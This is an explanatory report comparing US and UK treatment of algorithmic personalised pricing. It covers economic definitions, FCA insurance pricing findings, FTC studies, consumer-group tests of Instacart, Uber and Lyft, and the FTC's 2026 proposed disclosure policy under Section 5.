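# Personalised pricing by algorithm: disclosure duties and discrimination rules in the United States and the United Kingdom

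## What personalised pricing is and who regulates it

Personalised pricing means setting a price for an individual using data about them. A shop or an app might use a customer's past purchases, location or browsing to estimate the most they would pay for a product, which economists call willingness to pay, and then set the price to match. Two people looking at the same product at the same moment can therefore see different prices. Critics call the practice "surveillance pricing", as did the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, until 2025. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that businesses and the current FTC chair, Andrew Ferguson, have criticised the term.

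In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on when companies must disclose personalised prices. In the UK the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, began a study of home and motor insurance pricing in 2018 and later restricted what insurers may charge. The two bodies mostly regulate different products. The FTC's proposal concerns goods and services whose price people expect to be the same for everyone, such as groceries. It distinguishes these from insurance and credit, which the FCA regulates. Differences between American and British rules may therefore reflect the products they cover rather than a disagreement about fairness.

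### Other reasons why prices vary

Dynamic pricing means varying a price by time or place in response to supply and demand, for everyone in the same market. Airlines, hotels and ride-hailing apps all use it. According to *Dynamic pricing* (2025), a policy paper from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), such a price generally reflects live bookings, remaining capacity and the time left before the booking date. None of these is information about the individual customer. The CMA did not class Ticketmaster's sale of standing tickets for the band Oasis as dynamic pricing, because the prices had not adjusted to demand. Ticketmaster had sold some tickets at one price and, once those were gone, released the rest at a much higher one.

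Risk-based pricing, as in insurance and credit, sets a price from the expected cost of serving a customer. It uses data about the individual, so it is literally a form of personalised pricing, but it is useful to distinguish predicting what a customer will cost from predicting what they will pay. In its contribution to the OECD's *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (2018), the UK government defined personalised pricing as using information about people's conduct or characteristics to charge them different prices according to how price-sensitive the business thinks they are. It excluded price differences that come from genuine differences in cost. The FTC's short definition, which appears in MLex's *US FTC seeking input on enforcement policy on personalized pricing* (2026), is also based on what a company believes an individual is willing to spend.

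Group discounts are older than personalised pricing. A cinema charges students less because students as a group have less money and stay away if tickets are expensive. Economists call this third-degree price discrimination. Second-degree discrimination offers everyone the same menu, such as a lower unit price for a bulk pack, and lets buyers choose from it. First-degree discrimination, which is mostly theoretical, charges each buyer the most they are willing to pay. Personalised pricing moves from group discounts towards first-degree discrimination as data lets companies divide their customers into ever smaller groups.

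### Hard cases

A rideshare surge is dynamic pricing if the fare rises because many people in one neighbourhood want cars and few drivers are nearby. The increase can be very local and still apply to anyone who requests that ride. In the *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), the FTC accepts such fares as something consumers expect, and contrasts them with a rideshare company charging a user more because the user's phone has no rival apps installed. The passenger might see the same fare in both cases. A company can also multiply a surge by a personal adjustment, in which case only the adjustment is personalised.

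Student discounts are harder to classify because the definitions disagree. The UK contribution to the OECD in effect covers prices set "on an individual or group basis", and cites student discounts as a long-standing way to personalise prices using an observable characteristic. But a cinema uses only one fact, which the student volunteers by showing a card, and it displays both prices to everyone. The FTC is concerned with prices that defeat a reasonable expectation of uniformity, which a posted student price hardly does. The case would be different if a website guessed from browsing data that a visitor was a student and changed the price without telling them.

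Coupons also differ in whether they use personal data. The textbook chapter *Monopoly* uses the coupon in a free newspaper as an example of buyers sorting themselves. Somebody who spends 20 minutes finding a $5 saving earns the equivalent of $15 an hour, which attracts people with more time than money. Anyone can use that coupon, so the price doesn't depend on personal data. A loyalty app, by contrast, may analyse a member's purchases and issue a coupon to that member alone. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), counts individual discounts, coupons and loyalty incentives as personalised pricing. Many state legislators would prefer to exempt them. WilmerHale's *Personalized Pricing*, another law firm's guide, describes 2026 state bills that would ban personalised pricing but exempt loyalty programmes, coupons and temporary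 sales. The exemption is awkward economically because a high list price with a personal discount for some customers can produce the same final prices as a low list price with a personal surcharge for the others.

In a randomised price test, a grocery app might show a jar at £4.00 to half its visitors, chosen at random, and at £4.40 to the rest. The test falls outside the definition of personalised pricing because nothing about the visitors determines which price they see. It falls within the definition if the company uses personal data to choose who sees the higher price, or uses the results to set later prices for particular kinds of shopper. WilmerHale reports a study of the delivery company Instacart in which some shoppers saw prices up to 23 per cent higher than others for identical items in the same store at the same time. Either random testing or personalised pricing could produce such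 a gap, so an investigator has to find out how the software assigned the prices.

### How an algorithm arrives at a price

A pricing system needs forecasts of the cost of supplying the product and of how demand responds to price. It uses these to compute a margin, the amount it adds to cost. For a shop, the cost forecast may be little more than the wholesale price. When a system uses personal data, it usually does so to forecast demand.

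Let e stand for price sensitivity: the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. (Economists call it the price elasticity of demand and drop the minus sign.) A single shopper either buys or does not, so for an individual e describes how quickly the chance of a purchase falls as the price goes up, which a company estimates from the behaviour of similar shoppers. The standard derivation, set out in Lipczynski's textbook *Industrial Organization* (2017), starts from the rule that profit is highest when the revenue from one more sale equals the cost of one more sale. To make that extra sale the company has to lower its price a little for everyone, so the extra revenue is less than the price; it equals price × (1 − 1/e). Setting this equal to cost and rearranging gives

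price = cost × e/(e − 1).

Suppose a product costs £60 to supply. A shopper with e = 4 pays 60 × 4/3 = £80, and a shopper with e = 3 pays 60 × 3/2 = £90. The £10 difference comes entirely from the forecast of how each shopper will react to the price.

These prices earn the company the most profit. At £80, on 100 sales to shoppers with e = 4, a 1 per cent rise brings in an extra 80p on each sale, or about £80 in total. It also loses 4 sales with a margin of £20 each, or £80, so the company gains nothing by changing the price. With e = 3, the same rise from £80 still brings in about £80 but loses only 3 sales, or £60, so the company should keep raising the price until it reaches £90. At that price, a 1 per cent rise on 100 sales brings in about £90 and loses 3 sales with a margin of £30 each, which is also £90.

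If the company had to charge both shoppers the same price, it would choose one between £80 and £90. Personalisation therefore helps the more price-sensitive shopper and hurts the less sensitive one, which is why economists do not treat it as harmful in every case. It may also let some people buy who would otherwise have gone without, and a rival may use the same data to undercut the company. But the less sensitive shopper is not necessarily richer. They may have no other shop nearby, or lack the time or skill to compare prices, and the UK contribution to the OECD warns that who pays more may have little to do with ability to pay.

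The formula works only if e is greater than 1, since otherwise the company would always gain by charging more. It also assumes some market power and no resale, since the company could not sustain the higher price if the £80 shopper could buy for the £90 shopper. The textbook chapter *Pricing with Market Power* cautions that the formula is not "plug-and-play", because the markup and the cost generally depend on the price chosen. A real system tries many prices against a demand model instead of inserting one fixed e. The formula still shows what is new about personalised pricing, which uses a separate estimate of e for each customer, while a shop that adds the same percentage to cost for everybody uses one estimate for all of them.

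### Two kinds of pricing in one insurance premium

Insurance is the hardest case because a single quote can combine risk-based pricing with a margin set from willingness to pay. Suppose an insurer expects one driver to cost £60 (£50 in claims and £10 in expenses) and judges that driver to have e = 3. It expects a second driver to cost £67.50 (£57.50 in claims and the same expenses) and judges e to be 4. The formula gives both drivers a premium of £90, but the insurer earns £30 on the first and £22.50 on the second. Neither the drivers nor a regulator looking only at the premiums could tell that the first driver is paying for being unlikely to shop around and the second for being a worse risk.

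The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), an interim report on home and motor insurance, divides the price before tax into expected claims cost (the insurer's forecast of what it will pay in claims on a policy), the firm's own costs, and a margin. Most firms determined the margin for individual customers, and only one firm in the sample applied a uniform margin to all its business.

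To set the margin, insurers built demand models alongside their risk models. A conversion model estimated how many people would accept a new quote at different prices, and a retention model did the same for customers deciding whether to renew. Other models forecast income from add-ons and from customers who pay in instalments. Many firms combined these into a "lifetime value", the profit they expected from a customer over several years, discounted to the present. This allowed prices below cost, which the simple formula can never give, and some insurers did sell new policies at a loss because they expected to recover it when the customer renewed. They also kept the demand models up to date by continuously making small price changes and watching how many customers bought or left.

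The part of a premium that covers expected claims is hard to separate from the insurer's margin, because the same data can be used to set both. The FCA found that insurers used a policyholder's age, the number of children in the family or the presence of a smoke detector to set margins as well as to forecast claims. Assessing an insurer's use of age therefore requires knowing which model uses it and how much each model contributes to the final price. The consumer group Which? similarly complained that price differences beyond those explained by risk are often difficult to identify from outside. The FCA's later reforms did not abolish individual margins. Its final report of 2020, as quoted in Actuarial Post's *Willis Towers Watson comments on the FCA GI pricing report*, concluded that stopping price optimisation completely could weaken competition and leave consumers worse off overall.

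### Who regulates what

In the United States, the FTC has the widest reach. It enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly in almost any trade. Congress has not given it power to ban personalised pricing outright, so it has to show that a particular company's conduct was deceptive or unfair. Section 5, in the U.S. Code's *Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission* (2018), also exempts banks, federal credit unions, common carriers and air carriers, among others.

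The FTC's power to demand information is broader than its power to sue under Section 5. Under Section 6(b) of the same Act, it can order companies to provide information for a study without accusing them of wrongdoing. In October 2026 it sent 6(b) orders to nine companies, which *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (Faye James, 2026) lists as Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. The orders cover how the companies set prices and, for some, gig workers' pay, and whether either varies with personal data or loyalty membership. Three of the nine are airlines, so the study may well find fares that the FTC cannot challenge under Section 5.

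Insurance is regulated mainly by the states. Under the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act, the FTC's authority over an insurer's practices depends on whether state law already regulates them. The U.S. Supreme Court had kept the FTC out of states that regulated those practices, and in 1960 it treated as a separate question whether regulation by an insurer's home state could also displace the FTC in other states. In practice, the state insurance regulator is the relevant authority for an ordinary car or home policy.

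State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, work alongside the FTC and do not have to rely on its legal theories. WilmerHale describes two approaches from January 2026. New York's attorney general demanded information from Instacart to check whether it had complied with a state law on price notices. California's attorney general opened an inquiry into retail, grocery and hotel pricing under the state's privacy statute, asking whether companies had used personal information in ways their customers would not reasonably expect.

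The UK divides regulation by sector. The FCA regulates insurers, lenders and other financial firms, and unlike the FTC it can limit the price itself, for instance by capping it or restricting how far prices may differ between customers. Its Consumer Duty also requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The CMA is the main regulator for most other consumer markets. Consumer law does not generally forbid a pricing strategy, but it requires businesses to give people the information they need to make an informed decision. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can decide for itself that a company has broken that law and fine it up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. The CMA also enforces competition law, which could apply if a dominant company used personalised prices to exploit customers or drive out rivals.

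The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law in every sector, including when companies use personal data to set prices. A British insurer that uses browsing data to set its margin answers to the FCA for the premium and to the Commissioner for the data. A supermarket doing the same answers to the CMA and the Commissioner. Equality law applies to both companies.

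## What investigators have found about how companies personalise prices

Personalised pricing is hard to detect from outside because shoppers usually see only their own price. Consumer groups test for it by having many people look up the same product at the same moment. They can measure how far the prices differ, but they cannot explain why without access to the software. The FTC can demand the records that would explain the differences, but so far it has published findings only about firms that sell pricing tools, not about the shops, airlines and apps that use them.

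### The FTC's first study

In July 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to eight companies: Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, Accenture, McKinsey, Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS and Task Software. It called them intermediaries because they supply software or advice that other businesses use to set prices. The FTC asked how each product worked, where its data came from, who had bought it and how it might affect the prices people pay.

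All five commissioners voted for the study, including Ferguson, who did not yet chair the agency. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) argued that Congress and the public should know how companies use private data to set prices, even if the practice breaks no law. He objected to the name "surveillance pricing" because it assumed the wrongdoing the study was supposed to look for.

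The FTC (2025) published its staff's first findings in January 2025, days before President Trump took office. They draw on documents from six of the eight companies, all except JPMorgan Chase and Task Software. Staff described three kinds of tool. Price-targeting software recommends a price for each product, sometimes for each buyer. Segmentation software sorts customers into groups so that a shop can send each group different coupons. Ranking software changes the order in which products appear but not their prices, so someone the software classifies as a new parent may see the more expensive baby thermometers first. Ranking can raise what a person spends, but it isn't strictly personalised pricing, since everyone would pay the same for the same thermometer.

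These tools can use very detailed data. Some record a visitor's IP address (which gives a rough location), device, browser and language setting, as well as how far the visitor scrolls, which product names they highlight with the mouse and how much of a video they watch. A shop can add its own records, such as past purchases, gender or birthday, and import more from data brokers. Some software joins all this into one profile, using a browser cookie or the email address a customer gives at the checkout, so what a person does at a touchscreen in a shop can affect the promotions they see months later. The software can also infer things the customer never stated. Someone who sorts products from cheapest to most expensive may be watching their spending, and a parent who picks fast delivery for infant formula may be too rushed to compare prices.

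In one of the clearest examples of personalised pricing in the findings, a pharmacy could send a discount code for over-the-counter medicine to occasional buyers but not to regular customers, having inferred that the regulars will buy anyway. The regulars have a low e in the pricing formula, so the pharmacy earns more by charging them full price. Other tools barely personalise prices, such as one that could set the price of eggs for a whole group of stores from their combined sales.

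All these cases are hypothetical. The FTC said it releases material from a 6(b) study only after aggregating or anonymising it to protect trade secrets, and it blacked out the details of the company documents cited in its footnotes, so readers can't tell whether any pharmacy has done this. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, said that retailers "frequently use" personal information to set tailored prices, but her staff wrote mostly about what the tools could do and warned that their findings might not be representative. The intermediaries had at least 250 clients between them, but that number includes manufacturers and wholesalers that sell to other businesses, and it doesn't separate shops that priced by person from shops that priced by store. Some intermediaries also disputed that their tools set individual prices.

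The findings are most limited on how these products affect prices. Several intermediaries reported that their products increased clients' revenue by 2 to 5 per cent, or their margins by 1 to 4 per cent. These figures come from the companies' own documents and marketing. Margins can rise because the software cuts costs or because it raises prices, and the staff did not separate out how much of the increases was due to personal data.

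The FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to publish the summaries. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, Ferguson objected that the agency had never before released summaries of this kind from an unfinished 6(b) study, and accused the majority of rushing to meet a political deadline. He argued that hypothetical examples cannot replace findings of fact, and that companies may cooperate less if they expect the agency to release damaging material before they have finished answering its questions.

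The dissenters had a point about the evidence, since the summaries don't establish what any particular retailer did. A final report might have done so, and Ferguson wrote that he expected a valuable one. But he became chair within days and closed the public comment period less than a week after it opened, according to Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025). Smalley's *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (2026) reports that he also announced he was ending the study and would not release the full findings.

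### The second study and the House inquiry

On 28 October, the FTC (2026) announced a new study, this time of companies that set their own prices. The commissioners approved it 2–0, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Orders 9 Companies to Explain Personalized Pricing* (2026). All nine companies, including Delta, Uber and Walmart, must show whether their prices vary with personal data or loyalty membership. The ride-hailing and delivery companies must also document the inputs, tools and procedures they use to adjust prices and pay. The FTC believes some of these companies may vary the pay they offer drivers according to drivers' phone use and the jobs they have accepted before.

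When it announced the study, the FTC said it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the first one. That criticism is harsh, because staff never got to finish the first study, but the shift from intermediaries to shops makes sense. An intermediary can explain what its software recommends, but the shop knows whether it followed the recommendation and often supplied the customer data too.

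None of the answers is public yet. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to respond, so the earliest possible deadline is 12 December 2026. If a company doesn't answer, the FTC can ask a federal court to compel it to. James notes that the FTC has given no timetable for releasing its findings.

Meanwhile, several of the nine have issued denials that differ in what they rule out. Walmart's is the broadest. In *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing*, Wenk (2026) quotes its chief executive, John Furner, as writing that a customer's income, shopping history, urgency or apparent willingness to pay won't change the price. Delta says it has never used fares that target customers with individual offers based on personal data, and is neither testing nor planning them. Target says it does not use personal information to *raise* prices, which does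 not rule out a high list price with personal discounts. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that JetBlue and Instacart have also denied personalising prices.

In March 2026 James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Booking, Expedia, Uber, Lyft and Instacart for documents on their pricing policies. The committee's announcement, *Comer Investigates Use of Artificial Intelligence to Set Prices for Consumers* (2026), cites a report of two Uber users who were quoted $76.82 and $23.92 for the same trip in the same period, but one pair of quotes isn't enough to establish why the prices differed. In September the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked the FTC for a briefing on its proposed policy and on any open investigations. Comer wrote that several of the companies own patents on technology for tracking customers' behaviour, including their shopping history and demographics.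 A company may own a patent without using the method, and his letter included none of the companies' answers.

### Instacart's price tests

Without company records, investigators get their best evidence of the prices people see from outside tests. In September 2025, the US product-testing non-profit Consumer Reports and two US advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, tested grocery prices on Instacart. They recruited 437 volunteers and ran live tests in four cities, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025). *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) describes five experiments in which volunteers looked up the same products from the same store at the same time and took screenshots of the prices.

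After checking the submissions, the investigators analysed those of 193 volunteers. James reports that about three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price and that basket totals differed by about 7 per cent on average. At a store in Seattle, some shoppers saw a box of crackers at $3.99 and others at $4.89, a gap of 23 per cent that was among the widest, according to 6abc's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025).

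These results show that different people saw different prices, but not that the differences depended on personal data. Instacart said it had assigned customers to test groups at random, and that it does not use personal, demographic or individual behavioural information to set item prices online. To check this, the investigators would have needed to find out whether the people who saw higher prices had something in common. With 193 volunteers across five experiments, or about 40 in each, they could have detected only a very strong pattern.

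Random price tests can be a step towards personalised pricing if a retailer uses the results to estimate how price-sensitive different kinds of customer are. In 2022 Instacart bought Eversight, which makes AI software for price tests, and it said ten retailers were using the software at the time of the investigation. The aim was to help retailers learn what prices customers would pay, according to *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The investigation offers no evidence that Instacart or its retailers went on to set prices for particular kinds of customer.

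Instacart announced the end of the programme on 22 December 2025, 13 days after the report came out. In the investigators' survey of US adults, 72 per cent of those who had used Instacart in the past year said they did not want it to charge different users different prices for any reason, so their objection did not depend on whether the company had used personal data.

### Uber and Lyft

In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports investigated ride-hailing prices for *Different Prices for the Same Ride*. Volunteers checked prices on 30 routes, 15 on each of two apps, generally within six minutes of one another and often within the same minute. In another part of the investigation, volunteers in Portland, Oregon, bought rides. In all, 174 people took part. All 30 routes had at least two groups of prices 5 per cent or more apart, and the median gap between the lowest and highest groups was 42.4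 per cent. On a Kansas City route, 55 people saw 29 different prices.

Consumer Reports (2026) first put the median at about 50 per cent. Uber then matched the anonymised test data to its own records and pointed out three mistakes, one of them by a volunteer who had priced Uber Reserve, which is generally more expensive, instead of ordinary rides. Removing that volunteer's five prices lowered the median from 49.8 to 42.4 per cent. Such a large change from removing five quotes shows that the median depends heavily on extreme values, as Uber had already complained. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) reports, from partial data, that over 80 per cent of fares before discounts were within 5 per cent of the median for their route. On one New York route, 17 of the 29 quotes fell within two cents of each other.

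Much of the spread in fares comes from discounts. At 5.47 pm in Phoenix, 18 volunteers saw Uber fares of roughly $55 to $60 before discounts. Thirteen of them received promotions of various sizes, and final prices ranged from $41.21 to $56.96. At 8.26 pm in Atlanta, 37 volunteers mostly saw Lyft fares of about $12.93 or $14.99 before discounts, but final prices ranged from $2.28 to $14.99.

Both companies say they use personal data for discounts and promotions, for instance to win back people who have stopped using the app. So both apps do personalise prices, although we know this from the companies' own admissions rather than from the test. Neither company has provided a full list of the factors it uses.

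Base fares are harder to judge. Uber and Lyft deny personalising them, and Consumer Reports does not dispute this but questions whether market conditions alone can explain the gaps. Uber replies that its prices can change within seconds, while a screenshot records only the minute. The app also holds each rider's quote for a time so they can decide. Two phones side by side can report slightly different locations, which changes the estimated route and pickup time. Lyft adds that its system may register dozens of people checking one route as a rise in demand. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who has audited both companies' pricing, doubts that a few dozen people could have had such a large effect in the places tested.

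The test can't settle the argument because results like the Atlanta fares have several possible explanations. If Lyft changed its price once during that minute, everyone who asked before the change would have seen one fare and everyone who asked afterwards the other. A random price test would also produce two groups, and so would software that sorted riders by their personal data. To tell which happened, researchers would need the exact time of each request and the inputs to each quote, which outsiders generally can't get. Uber probably has both for its own rides. In mid-June it said it could not match the partial data it had received to its records, but by 25 June it had used test data from Consumer Reports to re-identify the volunteers and find the prices it had quoted them.

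Patent filings and privacy policies give some idea of what the companies could use to personalise prices. Lyft's filings describe a score for willingness to pay, and its privacy policy says it may infer a rider's gender from their first name. Uber's filings describe using data on how quickly and accurately someone types an address, how they walk and the angle at which they hold their phone. Uber says neither individual behaviour nor customer segments affect rider prices. Lyft says it does not segment its customers or use behavioural data to set base prices.

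Consumer Reports also found discounts that looked false. For 12.4 per cent of the advertised discounts, the reduced fare was still higher than the median fare for riders on the same route who had no discount. In July Consumer Reports (2026) asked the FTC to investigate both these offers and the wider price differences under Section 5. Uber answers that the route's median is the wrong comparison, because a rider who pays $11 for a trip that would have cost $12 has received a real discount even if the median is $10. This dispute is about what the fare would have been without the discount, so it would arise even if neither company used personal data.

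### Who gains and who loses

Finding that a company personalises its prices doesn't settle whether its customers are worse off. Suppose a product costs £50 to supply, and of ten shoppers, five would pay up to £100 and five up to £70. If the company must charge everyone the same price, it will choose £100, which makes a profit of £250 on five sales, over £70, which would make £200 on ten. The other five shoppers go without. If the company can tell the two groups apart, it can keep charging the first group £100 and offer the second group £65. The second group can then buy the product for £5 less than the most they would have paid, the company makes an extra £75, and nobody is worse off.

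Now suppose only three shoppers would pay £100 and seven would pay £70. The best single price is £70, which earns a profit of £200, compared with £150 at £100. Everyone buys, and three shoppers pay £30 less than they were willing to. With personalised prices, the company can charge those three £100, which transfers £90 from them to the company and benefits nobody else. The company's software could be identical in the two cases. The outcome depends on how many customers of each kind there are and what single price the company would otherwise have charged, both of which have to be measured.

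Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra studied personalised pricing at the recruitment website ZipRecruiter in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). They offered new business customers random prices, used the responses to model how price-sensitive each customer was, and then tested personalised prices on further customers. More than 60 per cent of customers would be better off with personalised prices than with the most profitable single price. Customers as a group would still lose, because the minority who would pay more would lose more in total than the majority would gain.

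Consumer Reports cites a 2017 version of this research on ZipRecruiter as finding that personalisation could increase profits by 55 per cent. In the 2023 version, the 55 per cent comes from moving to the most profitable single price, and personalisation adds a further 19 per cent. ZipRecruiter had been charging less than that single price, so fewer customers would gain from personalisation if it were compared with what the company actually charged. ZipRecruiter's customers were employers paying to advertise jobs, and households buying groceries may respond differently.

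An experiment at one company also can't show how its rivals would react. A company with a single price may hesitate to cut it to attract a rival's customers, because it would then earn less from its own. With personalised pricing, it can offer the cut only to the rival's customers, and the rival may have to respond. Using a mathematical model, Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou find in *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (2024) that personalised pricing helps consumers and hurts companies if most people buy from one of the companies, but does the opposite if many people buy from none. Consumers can also be worse off when only some companies have the data to personalise prices than when all or none do.

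In its letter to the FTC, Consumer Reports cites Rhodes and Zhou to support the concern that companies can take more from customers in concentrated markets. Uber and Lyft control roughly 95 per cent of US ride-hailing. Rhodes and Zhou's model gives that concern some support, since having few competitors makes it more likely that many people don't buy at all. But Consumer Reports also accepts that some riders may benefit, by paying less or by taking a trip they would otherwise have skipped, and asks the FTC to weigh this.

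In *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence from a ride-hailing platform where drivers bid for trips and riders choose between cheaper and quicker rides. These choices reveal how much each rider will pay to save time. The economists estimated that if the platform used that information to personalise its prices, riders as a group would lose slightly, while the platform and its drivers would gain more than the riders lost. The platform could capture much of the extra profit by basing prices on waiting times instead of riders' data, and riders would then be better off.

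Nobody can make a similar calculation from the tests of Instacart, Uber and Lyft. The volunteers recorded the prices they saw, but not whether they would have bought at a different price, and the investigators could not know what each company would have charged if it had to set one price for everyone.

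## When hiding a personalised price is deceptive or unfair under US law

Personalised pricing helps some customers and hurts others, and the balance varies by market. The FTC can act against a company that hides the practice without first settling who gains overall. On 19 August 2026 it proposed an enforcement policy statement, which explains how it intends to apply existing law. Where customers reasonably expect that a price will not depend on their personal data, the FTC wants a company that personalises it to tell them so clearly, including the basis for the price and the types of data used. It considers failure to do so likely to be deceptive or unfair under Section 5.

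The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comments. The FTC later extended the comment deadline from 18 to 25 September. The chair of the House Oversight Committee, who supports the proposal, asked in September when the agency expected to finish. The FTC had not announced a final version by early November.

The FTC needs to satisfy only one of two separate tests, deception or unfairness. Deception depends mainly on what customers believed, and unfairness depends mainly on how the practice harmed them.

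### The deception argument

A practice is deceptive under the FTC's 1983 policy if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they decide. Federal appeals courts have largely followed this policy. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

The argument that hiding a personalised price is deceptive has three premises, any of which a company could contest: shoppers reasonably expect to see the same price as everybody else, a company that says nothing leaves them with a false belief, and shoppers could have acted on the truth.

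The FTC bases the expectation of a common price on longstanding practice. Someone who takes a box of cereal off a shelf assumes that the price on the label applies to every shopper in the store, and the FTC believes people assume the same about a product page on a website. BCLP's *Second Sweep* (2026) points out that the FTC cites no survey to show this, and adds that the expectation is hard to measure because companies have long offered discounts and loyalty benefits that appear only at the checkout.

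That objection is stronger online than in a shop. Online shoppers are used to voucher codes, members' prices and emailed offers, so they may well have a looser idea of what a listed price means. The proposal's closest evidence is a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 67 per cent of Americans said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their personal data. People who know so little are unlikely to suspect that the data affects a price, but the survey doesn't show what they assume about prices.

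The FTC could probably bring a case without a survey. In *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), which the agency cites for its deception test, a federal appeals court let it determine what an advertisement implied from the advertisement alone, provided the implication was reasonably clear. A company could still commission its own survey and ask the court to prefer it.

MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026) reports that NetChoice, a technology trade group, has asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, citing a lack of evidence of a widespread problem. The FTC accepts that nobody understands well how common personalised pricing is. But NetChoice's objection is hard to reconcile with BCLP's. If few companies personalise their prices, shoppers are right to expect a common price, and a company that departs from it without telling them is more likely to mislead them. Rarity would be a reason for the FTC to spend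 its money elsewhere, but it does little to show that the practice is lawful.

A more serious difficulty is that shoppers' expectation of a uniform price can fade as pricing customs change. Baker McKenzie's *United States FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026) describes the FTC's theory as strongest where customary practice leads shoppers to expect the same price at the same time and place. If most grocers personalised their prices and most shoppers knew it, a grocer could argue that its silence had misled nobody. Secret personalisation would not weaken the expectation, however common it became, because the test concerns what people reasonably believe, and a practice they never see can't change that. But news coverage, notices on other companies' websites and the FTC's own warnings could all weaken it. The legal risk is probably greater for the first companies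 in a market to personalise than for those that start after customers know about the practice.

The FTC has not always treated silence as deceptive. In 1984 it decided a case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel at the driver. It held that a seller who says nothing about a subject does not deceive buyers unless the circumstances give the silence a meaning, because buyers hold many mistaken beliefs and a seller is not responsible for every one. The FTC found the company's failure to warn drivers unfair rather than deceptive.

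A displayed price may well be a circumstance that gives silence a meaning. Most shoppers who see milk labelled $4.40 would assume the shop charges everyone that price. An app that displays "your price" gives them less reason to assume this. The FTC supports its position on silence with a 1965 Supreme Court decision, in which the Court described it as deceptive to present an ordinary price as a special reduction, even if the buyer gets good value. The decision helps the FTC on one point, because it means a personalised price can be deceptive without being excessive. But the seller in that example made a false claim, which is easier to call deceptive than silence.

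Companies that make claims about their prices face more legal risk. A retailer breaks the rule if it states or implies that a personalised price is open to everyone, and may also break it by misdescribing why a customer is getting a particular price. The FTC's example is a shopper who believes a price is a reward for past purchases when the retailer has actually used data about the shopper's disposable income or habits at other shops to raise it. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone*, a law firm's guide, calls this kind of mismatch the cleanest deception claim in the proposal. An investigator can compare the words of the promotion with what the software did, without needing a theory about what shoppers expect of a price label.

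The FTC argues that personalisation is material because a shopper who knew about it could browse privately, use a virtual private network (which disguises where a visitor is connecting from), go to a retailer that charges everyone the same prices, or not buy at all. The first two would defeat only some systems, because a shop that bases prices on purchases made through an account can recognise a customer who logs in from any connection. But a fact can be material even if the shopper has no way of getting a lower price from the same company, as long as the shopper might have gone somewhere else.

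Materiality is harder to show for customers whose personalised price is lower than the common price would have been, because they have less reason to leave and have lost no money. BCLP observes that the FTC seems more concerned with increases than with reductions, and all seven examples in the proposal involve somebody paying more. The disclosure duty has no exception for reductions, however, and InfoLawGroup suggests that retailers who personalise by cutting their regular prices ask for clarification. It also notes that the FTC does not address coupons or loyalty discounts. It is therefore unclear how the proposal treats a company that sets a high list price and gives most customers a personal discount. The few who pay full price have seen a price that is, in one sense, available to everybody.

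### The unfairness test

Under the test Congress wrote into Section 5, a practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC can meet this test without proving that anyone held a false belief, so hiding a personalised price could be unfair even if a court found the expectation of a common price too vague to support a deception claim.

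In one of the FTC's examples, a grocery chain charges a delivery customer more for milk because its data shows several children in the household. Suppose the chain charges most households $4.00 a carton and households with several children $4.40. A family that buys three cartons a week at the higher price would pay $62.40 more over a year, and 100,000 such families would together pay $6.24 million more. The FTC has long held that a small loss to each of many people can add up to a substantial injury.

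The size of the injury depends on what the chain would otherwise have charged. If it had to set one price for everyone, it might choose $4.10. Each family would have lost 30 cents a carton instead of 40, and every other household would have saved 10 cents. The FTC asserts only that the higher price "may be a substantial injury". In court it would need an estimate of the common price, which outside tests of Instacart and Uber could not supply.

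Whether customers can avoid the injury depends largely on what they know. A family that has never heard of the surcharge has no reason to compare prices. It also can't stop the chain from collecting the information, or correct the record if the chain has counted children who have left home. A family that knows about the surcharge can't avoid it by changing the number of children it has, but it can buy its milk from another seller.

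The FTC argues that companies can achieve any benefits of personalised pricing without concealing it. On this argument, a court would compare a hidden personalised price with a disclosed one, instead of with a common price, so the savings that personalisation brings to price-sensitive customers would not count in the company's favour. The FTC can then accept that some customers gain from personalised pricing, as it does when it cites the ZipRecruiter and ride-hailing research, and still treat secrecy as unfair.

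The argument assumes that personalisation would survive disclosure. The FTC cites a 2020 study by Anna Priester and colleagues, which found that customers consider prices based on their personal information less fair than prices set for broader groups. If enough customers left after learning how a retailer set its prices, the retailer might return to a common price, and those who had been paying less would lose their lower prices. A company could therefore argue that secrecy preserves a benefit. But in making that argument to a judge, it would effectively admit that customers would object if they knew, which would help the FTC prove that the fact is material.

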